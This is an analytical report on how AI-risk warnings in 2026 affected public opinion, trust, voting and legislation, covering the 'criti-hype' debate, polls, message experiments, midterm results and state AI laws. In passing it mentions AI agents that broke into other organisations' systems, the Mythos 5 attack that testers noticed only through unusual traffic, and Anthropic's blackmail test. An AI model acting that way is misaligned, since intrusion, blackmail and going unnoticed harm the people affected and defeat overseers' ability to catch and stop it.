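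*The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war ranked highest in Gallup's October survey of how important various issues were to people's votes for Congress. EconoTimes adds that 30% of registered voters rated data-centre construction extremely important, which is surprisingly high. But a data centre can raise local electricity bills, and a voter can be angry about that without thinking about AI takeover. *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (PBS News, 2026) reports that on election day, about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy. The remaining 3 in 10 or so were split among all other issues, including AI.

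None of this shows that scares lowered AI's salience, which was already so low that it could hardly fall. The scares of 2026 probably failed to make AI a leading issue for most voters, but that doesn't mean they made voters take AI risk less seriously.

Voters had other reasons to rank AI low. One is that other issues competed with it. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 registered voters wanted the next Congress to give the cost of living the highest priority, and roughly 7 in 10 said the same of ending the war. Another is that AI gave voters little basis for choosing between the parties. In Pew's July survey, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, and the next highest share for any issue was 33%, on the budget deficit. People who rank issues by how much they might change their vote would put AI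 near the bottom, even if it frightened them.

### Where "criti-hype" came from

Cynicism would do a different kind of damage, because it would make people distrust the warning itself. What cynics suspect is usually called criti-hype, a term coined in 2021 by Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) quotes him defining it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He set out the idea in a blog post whose title begins "You're Doing It Wrong", according to Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*.

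Horning explains in *The postman always rings twice* that Vinsel was complaining about critics who fall for companies' claims. For example, a writer who warns that a social network can control its users' minds has accepted what the network tells its advertisers and repeated it to a new audience for free.

By autumn 2026, writers were also using the word for companies' warnings about their own products. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) calls it "hyperbolic self-criticism" that promotes the power of technology. The new meaning is a heavier accusation because it implies that executives have something to sell, whereas the critics Vinsel described had been taken in.

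### The case that the warnings are a sales pitch

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, makes the most careful version of the argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering enormous stock market listings when the September warnings came out, and that companies worth that much need to be selling something extraordinarily powerful. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails", he writes. Coxon had insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and Serazio replies that a warning can be true and still be good advertising, whether or not anybody intends it.

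Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of escaping agents attract press and impress investors while hiding the greater threat, the environmental damage that the companies do. Jones also suspects regulatory capture, in which established firms welcome costly rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them.

Jones thinks the danger from AI is real, and he mentions AI that builds biological weapons or attacks infrastructure. But after years of exaggerated predictions, he writes, he can no longer tell whether a new "catastrophe" is a catastrophe or a sign that a company is about to sell shares. On this view, the scares have left the public unable to recognise a serious warning. He describes his own reaction and his general impression of other people's, but gives no data on either.

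### Alexander's reply

In October, Scott Alexander, the blogger who had connected his own agent to Moltbook, called all these theories "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He argues that if companies had invented the fear, people with no company to promote would not share it. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. He also lists people who gave up jobs or money to warn the public. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity.

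Alexander also argues that company leaders had these fears before they started their companies. Dario Amodei took part in a long debate about the risk from superintelligence in October 2013, two years before OpenAI was founded and well before he co-founded Anthropic. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which developers would neglect safety. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs that might work with an international body similar to NATO. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win.

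### How well each side holds up

Alexander's evidence is strong against the claim that executives made up the danger, since nobody warning about AI in 2013 could have been preparing for a share sale in 2026. One of his examples is a little weaker than he suggests. He says that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he left to speak out. Hinton's warnings after that didn't benefit an employer, though. The argument about motives can also be applied to people who play down the danger. Yann LeCun, the most prominent AI pioneer who says he isn't worried, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, by Alexander's account.

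None of this rebuts Serazio, who never said that the warnings were insincere. Richard Seymour, writing in Jacobin, also grants that Coxon and his former colleague Evan Hubinger believe what they say. He thinks the belief drives AI development, because people who fear a careless rival's AI can tell themselves that they have to build it first. That explains how an honest warning could bring in money, and Alexander's evidence about sincerity doesn't contradict it. Alexander's argument is also weaker on why a company publicises a fear in a given month, since Amodei's views in 2013 can't settle that.

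The critics have not shown that the warnings sell anything. Serazio notes that investors put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI after the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause. That shows the letter didn't scare them off, but they may have been attracted by better models and growing sales, and might have invested more without the letter.

The Hou experiment offers some evidence against the "work emails" step, the inference from "it could kill us" to "it must be good at jobs". If ordinary people reasoned this way, reading the warnings should have raised their expectations that AI would replace human workers. Those expectations barely changed among the 97 people who read them. The group was small, and the result doesn't show how an investment fund reasons, but it is the only measurement either side could cite.

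Jones also overstates his case when he says that none of the alarms has come true. By the time he wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Those break-ins are very far from extinction, but whether they happened doesn't depend on anyone's motives or predictions. A reader who dismissed every warning as marketing would have dismissed those disclosures too.

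People can reject a forecast without dismissing the person who made it. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030 and complains that constant end-of-the-world talk has made things worse. But Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, also credits Coxon with revealing how people inside the laboratories think. He separates what Coxon was in a position to know from what he could only guess, and says that reporters rarely do. He also describes attempts to discredit Coxon with falsehoods about how long he had worked at Anthropic and unsupported claims that he was a Democratic operative. Such attacks can make people cynical about a warning even when nobody has staged anything.

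### Distrust of companies is not disbelief

The public has little trust in AI companies, as we would expect if talk of sales pitches had persuaded people. In late September, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,202 adults how much they trusted the leaders of AI companies, and 74% had little or no trust (45% said "not at all" and 29% said "not so much"). Another 21% said "some" and 3% said "a lot".

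The same people answered the question about human survival, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten it. Even if all of the 26% who did not express distrust of the leaders were concerned, the other 47% must have been people who distrusted them. So at least nearly two-thirds of the 74% who distrusted the leaders were still concerned, and the true share could be much higher.

Distrust therefore hasn't stopped most of these people from worrying, and it may add to their worry, since someone who thinks a company's leaders are greedy or dishonest has good reason to fear what they are building. Quinnipiac did not ask whether people thought the danger itself was a story made up for investors, which is different from distrusting the companies. Its release also doesn't include an earlier measure of trust, so the poll can't show whether the warnings lowered it. By then, people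 had plenty of other reasons to distrust AI companies, including jobs and data centres.

### What false alarms do in other fields

No experiment seems to have measured whether revealing that an AI scare was staged makes people doubt real AI risks. The closest evidence comes from other subjects, and it is mixed.

Weather forecasters have worried for decades that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. In a 2009 study of American tornadoes, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found more deaths and injuries in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. This is a correlation, but it is what we would expect if false alarms had made people less likely to take shelter. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found little such effect for hurricanes. They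 surveyed South Carolina residents after officials had twice called for evacuation in 1996 and both storms had hit elsewhere. The first false alarm had little influence on whether people left the second time.

In a laboratory study published in 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people decide, over many simulated nights, whether to pay for salting a town's roads. A computer advised them, and the researchers varied how often it raised a false alarm. People followed the advice less when false alarms were frequent, though lowering the rate slightly made no detectable difference. They made better decisions, and followed the advice more, when they also saw the probability of freezing. This is a problem for Jones, who mocks the round-number probabilities that AI researchers quote. A forecaster who says "10%" has not raised a false alarm if nothing happens. However, nobody can check a forecast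 of extinction the way people who salt roads can check theirs the next morning.

Debunking can also make people doubt true claims. In 2024 Emma Hoes, who co-wrote the headline experiments, and other colleagues published survey experiments run in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks and similar remedies for misinformation made people less likely to believe true claims as well as false ones. If the same happens with claims about AI, an article exposing the fake posts on Moltbook might also weaken belief in a careful report from a government laboratory.

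The loss of trust that follows false tornado warnings might not carry over to staged AI scares. The same weather service issues both the false warnings and the true ones, so people have an obvious source to distrust. The marketers behind Moltbook's viral screenshots had no connection with Britain's AISI, and audiences may well not hold the screenshots against it. But the marketers deceived people, while a forecaster who gets a tornado wrong has made an honest mistake, which people may forgive more easily. The first difference suggests a smaller effect for AI scares and the second a larger one, so we can't tell from the weather studies which to expect.

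### The missing experiment

A researcher could find out by giving four groups the same true report, such as AISI's account of the Mythos 5 attack, and varying what they see before it:

| Group | Sees first | Learns before the report |
|---|---|---|
| A | A story about a bridge repair | Nothing |
| B | A viral post in which a bot plots against humans | Nothing until the study ends |
| C | The same post | A journalist's proof that a person wrote it |
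| D | The same post | The same proof, from a safety researcher |

Comparing B with A would show the effect of the scare, and comparing C with B would show the effect of exposing it. Comparing only C with A would mix the two, so if the scare raised belief in the AISI report by four points and the exposure then lowered it by four, the study would show no effect. Group D matters because the person who traced Moltbook's viral screenshots to marketers worked for an institute that warns of extinction, and an audience might trust warnings more from someone who has just exposed a scare that would have helped their cause.

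Participants would say how much they believed the report, how much they trusted the people who wrote it, how likely they thought AI was to escape human control, and where AI ranked among the country's problems. They should also judge a second fake post. If group C doubted that post but still believed the report, the exposure would have taught them to tell the two apart, whereas if they doubted both, it would have made them cynical. The researcher could repeat the questions two weeks later, as Appel and colleagues did after their robot film.

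If answers on a 100-point scale typically vary by 25 points, about 1,100 people per group would give the study an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. Four groups would need about 4,400 people, fewer than the 4,800 that Hoes and Gilardi recruited for one of their headline experiments.

Another group could read about Anthropic's blackmail test after being told clearly that the office and the executive were invented. Readers in Hou and colleagues' study had that information, and their faith in safety testing still fell after they read the warnings. This suggests that researchers may lose little by disclosing that a test was staged, but the study can't confirm it because no group read the same account without the disclosure.

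## Does fear of AI turn into support for safety measures?

People who become more afraid of AI may want a law, a pause in development or no particular measure. Experiments provide some evidence about which messages lead to which demands, and the November 2026 elections gave Americans a chance to act on their views.

### Fearful and hopeful messages

For a master's dissertation at Oxford, a student randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups of about 300. Three groups each read a different version of an article explaining that future AI could cause a catastrophe if people misused it or it escaped human control. One version covered only the danger, one stressed promising work on preventing it, and one began with the danger and then turned to the promising work. The fourth group served as a comparison.

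| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How high is the existential risk from AI? | The frightening article raised answers most, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one |
| Should a federal agency regulate AI, as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines? | All three articles raised support, the hopeful one most, but the gaps between them could be due to chance |
| Should some AI development pause for six months? | The frightening article raised support most |
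| Do you intend to read or talk about AI risk in the next six months? | The frightening and hopeful articles both raised intentions slightly |

The frightening article had a fairly large effect on perceived risk. Among those who read it, 9% (about 27 people) gave the highest rating on the seven-point scale, compared with 2% (about 6 people) in the comparison group. With so few people, the true rise is plausibly between 3 and 11 percentage points. The share giving the lowest rating was a third as large as in the comparison group.

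Support for regulation was only slightly higher among readers of the hopeful article than among readers of the others, and people who felt more afraid while reading were more likely to support regulation. The common summary "hope works better than fear" therefore claims too much. Hopeful readers seem to have made up for feeling less fear because they thought regulation would work and found their article more credible. On this account, to support regulation, people need to believe both that there is a danger and that a rule would reduce it. The frightening article did more to convince readers of the danger, but less to convince them that a rule would help.

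Support for the pause was higher among more frightened readers and lower among more hopeful ones, perhaps because people who have just read that researchers are making progress see less reason to stop.

The student wrote all the articles and used only one for each tone, so some other difference between them may explain the results. The hopeful article also described actual safety work, so it gave readers information as well as a hopeful tone. The student warned that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The student also noted that Republicans already saw more risk than other people but supported regulation less, so people with the same fear can want different policies depending on their politics.

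Maskell (2022) reviews evidence from other subjects that fear appeals work best when they combine a threat with a sense that people can do something about it. *Effective AI Outreach*, by Wilson, describes a pilot study in which short explainers raised both concern and support for regulation. However, the study had only 100 participants, and Wilson has an interest in the result because he or she wants to build a mass movement for AI safety.

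Most staged spectacles, such as Moltbook's "purge" manifesto, present a threat without a remedy. If the Oxford result for articles also holds for shows, a frightening show should raise perceived risk a good deal and make a pause more attractive, but do little to convince people that any particular rule would work.

### Jobs and children against extinction

Campaigners also have to decide which danger to talk about. In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans messages about AI, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. It did a little better among 18- to 24-year-olds, who ranked it fourth.

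The researchers used maximum difference scaling, which forces people to choose between messages. Each screen showed four of the eighteen messages, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. Everyone completed 15 screens, so each person saw a given message three or four times on average. With nearly 16,000 screens in total, random error is a minor concern.

Another weakness is that the method measures only how messages compare with one another. Respondents had to pick a winner on every screen, so jobs could have come first even if none of the eighteen messages would persuade anybody to do anything. Existential risk could likewise have come last even if all eighteen were persuasive. The researchers wanted to know which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact their representative, but they did not observe whether respondents did either.

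Their focus groups give a reason to doubt the winning theme. Participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The most compelling message can therefore still produce few petitions. Children's safety may be the better choice for a campaign, since its three messages scored most consistently.

The Seismic Foundation, which led the research, had an interest in the result. It wants to mobilise the public, and a survey it ran in June 2025 had already suggested that jobs and relationships were promising subjects. The message test was meant to validate that strategy. But the team also regards extinction as a real danger and describes itself as part of the AI safety community, so it was reporting that its own side's central message had performed badly. That makes the finding more credible than if the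 sponsor's favourite message had won.

Trippenbach and colleagues saw no strong evidence that concern about existential risk was growing, but their test came before the hacking incidents of 2026. By September of that year, most Americans were concerned about human survival. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in an AP-NORC poll that month called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers.

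This makes the claim about concern out of date, but not the ranking of the messages. People can rate both goals as extremely important without choosing between them, but the 2025 test required a choice. "Human control" is also a much milder phrase than "extinction", and might make a respondent think of a faulty self-driving car. Only repeating the 2025 test would show whether existential risk has moved up the ranking.

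### Risk, trust and the wish to slow down

Surveys can show which existing beliefs go together with support for strict measures, whereas experiments measure the effect of one message. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed answers from 1,099 American adults to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, conducted between May and July 2023. Respondents rated four statements about risk on a seven-point scale, such as that AI might harm them personally or was likely to cause human extinction. They also rated statements about slowing AI down and banning some kinds of advanced AI.

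The table shows the change in support, in standard deviations, for a one-standard-deviation increase in each belief, with the other beliefs, age, politics and several other traits held constant.

| Belief | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is risky | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Government can be trusted to regulate AI | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| AI companies can be trusted | −0.14 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
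| AI systems can be trusted | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk mattered far more than any other factor. On the seven-point scale, people who scored about 1.6 points higher on perceived risk scored about three-quarters of a point higher on support for slowing AI and nearly a point higher on support for bans.

This fits the idea that fear leads to action, with two reservations. The risk score averages four statements, only one of which was about extinction. Respondents slightly disagreed with the extinction statement on average (3.86 out of 7), yet their support for banning AI smarter than humans averaged 4.66. Many people must therefore have backed a ban without thinking extinction likely. The survey also can't show whether people's fear came before their support.

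The result for government is less straightforward than the table suggests. People who reported more trust in governments in connection with AI, measured by a single question, were somewhat less likely to want AI slowed down (a correlation of −0.28). They also tended to trust AI companies and AI systems more, and people with more of that trust tended to support restrictions less. Trust in government went with more support for restrictions only when trust in AI companies and AI systems was held constant.

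The AIMS result suggests that distrust of companies explains some of the support for safety measures that people usually attribute to fear. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier, with a larger drop among adults under 30. The question covers businesses in general, not only AI developers. But a company chatbot that gives a customer bad advice could add to support for regulation even if nobody is thinking about an AI takeover.

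Respondents also supported mild and drastic measures about equally. Support averaged 4.79 for slowing AI, which might mean a public campaign, and 4.71 for bans, which might mean a worldwide prohibition on certain data centres.

### What broad support leaves out

Recent polls show strong support for AI regulation. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 91% of Americans said it was very or somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. In the same poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it.

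The second question seems to include a drawback, slower development, but most respondents may not have seen it as one, because most adults already thought AI was developing too fast and for them slowing down is a benefit. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a poll with the same problem. In that poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China. The possible drawback of careful development was losing ground to China, but slightly fewer than half of adults in the AP-NORC poll thought competing with China was highly important.

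People might feel the effects of a safety measure if it delayed medical research. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults that the polling firm Bryson Gillette ran for the Future of Life Institute that autumn. In it, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until such AI was proven safe. The firm did not ask whether respondents would still support the pause if it delayed a cancer drug by two years.

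Respondents in that survey could support several approaches at once. Nearly three-quarters backed slow, heavily regulated development, so more than a third of all adults must have backed both that and the pause, which are compatible because a pause might come first. At least a quarter of adults must also have supported regulating AI both like medicines and like software, since each was more popular than the pause. Those two positions are harder to reconcile, because a drug company has to prove that a medicine is safe before selling it, while most software needs no such approval. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, and at least as many supported heavy regulation.

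Support for a pause falls when people have to choose among options. Quinnipiac asked what American AI companies should do about the pace of development and offered four answers. Stopping work on powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated got 30%, and slowing down got 47%. The share supporting a pause was about twice as high in the survey that let people approve of everything. The polls were a year apart and worded the pause differently, but concern about AI hardly fell in that year, so a change of opinion probably doesn't explain the gap.

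The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes closest to showing what voters would choose. In June 2026 the institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, asked voters to choose between pairs of policies. Voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative they were paired with, and a proposal to override state AI laws did worst. These choices are better evidence than asking voters whether they approve of each policy on a list. But "mandatory standards" can mean almost anything from a form on a website to a government veto over new models, so voters who support the phrase could disagree about what a bill should require.

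People who want safeguards don't necessarily expect them. Half of the adults in the Bryson Gillette survey thought expert-level AI would be developed with minimal safeguards. The Oxford study suggests that fear leads people to support regulation when they believe it will work, so this pessimism may limit how hard they push for it.

### Did AI move votes in November 2026?

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms, with 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to their 44, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for its clients. The briefing described AI as a newly prominent issue that candidates from both parties had campaigned on. It listed their themes as job losses, utility bills linked to data centres, and children's use of chatbots, and did not include AI takeover.

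Campaign advertising shows a similar pattern. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found advertisements about holding technology companies to account in 136 federal and state governors' races, compared with two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. Most linked the companies to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Warnings about AI's dangers were one of several lesser themes. Tech Oversight campaigns against the power of large technology companies and wanted Democrats to keep using this message, so it had reason to count generously. Some of its examples concern tax breaks for Meta or donations by Elon Musk, which have little to do with AI.

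It argues, reasonably, that campaigns test their messages before spending heavily on them. If so, more than a hundred campaigns looked for the most effective message about technology companies, and most chose to talk about money. That fits the result of the Seismic test, and unlike in that test, people were spending their own funds.

Two polls gave very different results on how much AI mattered to voters. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres as the most important issue in their vote when the New York Times and Siena asked them to answer in their own words. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. These results can both be true because the exit poll asked about AI by name, while the Times/Siena poll took a single answer and did not mention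 AI.

The smaller number probably understates AI's effect, because a call-centre worker who expects a chatbot to take her job would most likely answer "the economy". Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) similarly argue in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that people did not vote on AI alone, but that it was connected to the issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and corruption. None of the usual answers is as closely related to fear of an AI takeover, so the open-ended question probably missed fewer of the voters who held that fear.

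Campaign spending and election results don't settle whether fear of AI turns into support for safety measures. Gage counts $72.3 million spent by AI-focused super PACs (political committees that can spend without limit as long as they act independently of candidates), with $44.4 million from groups favouring stricter rules and $27.9 million from industry-backed groups. Two of the groups favouring stricter rules tried to defeat eleven candidates, and all eleven lost. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost. But Republicans lost across the country, so a fair test would compare these candidates with similar members of their party in similar districts whom no AI group had supported or attacked.

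Before the election, industry groups accused safety groups of preparing to take credit for victories they hadn't caused. Afterwards, Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. The evidence seems to support this, although nobody has published an analysis that could rule out a small national effect.

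Votes on data centres are an important exception. Voters in dozens of places decided directly whether to restrict them, and 40 of 41 measures went against the industry. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) describes moratoriums, bans and, in one Ohio town, financial conditions on companies that want tax breaks. Unlike poll answers, these votes had consequences, since a town that bans a data centre gives up any taxes and construction work it would have brought.

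People's reasons for opposing data centres had little to do with fear of AI turning against humans. In March 2026, 65% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they opposed an AI data centre in their community. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* reports that 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. The ballot measures were also held in places where opponents had already organised, so the 40-of-41 result doesn't show that American towns in general would vote the same way.

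Yet these local votes may slow AI more than any safety law passed so far. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of the planned expansion of American data-centre capacity. If that happens, concern about electricity bills will have produced part of the slowdown that people worried about extinction have been asking for.

### What lawmakers did

Three state laws on the largest AI developers were in place by the time of the election, though not all had taken effect. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe their main requirements:

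| State | Main requirements | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, reports of serious incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York | Published safety frameworks, reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois | Yearly independent audits | 2028 for the audits |

New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and a first violation can cost them up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

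The September scare can't have caused these laws, because all three states had acted before Coxon resigned. The scare is a more plausible cause of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, three weeks after Coxon's posts. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) On 3 December six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Trump had dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a hoax shortly before, which suggests that some kind of pressure changed the politics. Whether it came from the warnings, the hacking incidents or the approaching election can only be inferred from the dates.

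Voluntary commitments can still have some force. The law firm WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making them, and to check that they match what the companies tell Congress and regulators. The firm expects the new Democratic majorities to use hearings and subpoenas to examine how developers test their models and monitor them after release.

Passing a federal law will be harder. Rijo (2026) writes in *Democrats win Congress* that the result upended Republican plans to override state AI laws, so the state rules will probably survive. But new federal legislation needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. By WilmerHale's count, even if every Democrat agreed, a two-thirds vote would also require 34 House Republicans and 12 senators from outside the party. Irwin and colleagues doubt that every Democrat will agree, since the party won with many different kinds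 of candidates and little consensus on AI.

### Showy remedies and dull ones

A frightening show might push people towards dramatic remedies, such as a ban or an off switch, and away from dull ones, such as audits and incident reports. The Oxford study offers some evidence for this. Its purely frightening article drew the most support for a pause but had no advantage in drawing support for a regulatory agency. No poll seems to have made people choose between a pause and a requirement to report incidents.

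Legislators have so far preferred undramatic remedies. The measures in California, New York and Illinois rely on documents, deadlines and auditors, as does the White House accord, in which companies agreed to hire auditors. Bans and moratoriums won where voters decided directly, but the main concern there was electricity bills.

An off switch is the remedy that best fits the films. By large margins in both parties, voters told the AI Policy Institute that the most powerful systems should be built only if people could shut them down and keep them under control. That condition is sensible, but an off switch helps only if someone knows that something has gone wrong. Britain's AI Security Institute learned of the Mythos 5 attack only from unusual data traffic, and Anthropic found its January incident months later. In both cases the testers could have stopped the models at any time, but no one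 had noticed the problem. Audits and reporting deadlines are meant to bring such problems to someone's attention.
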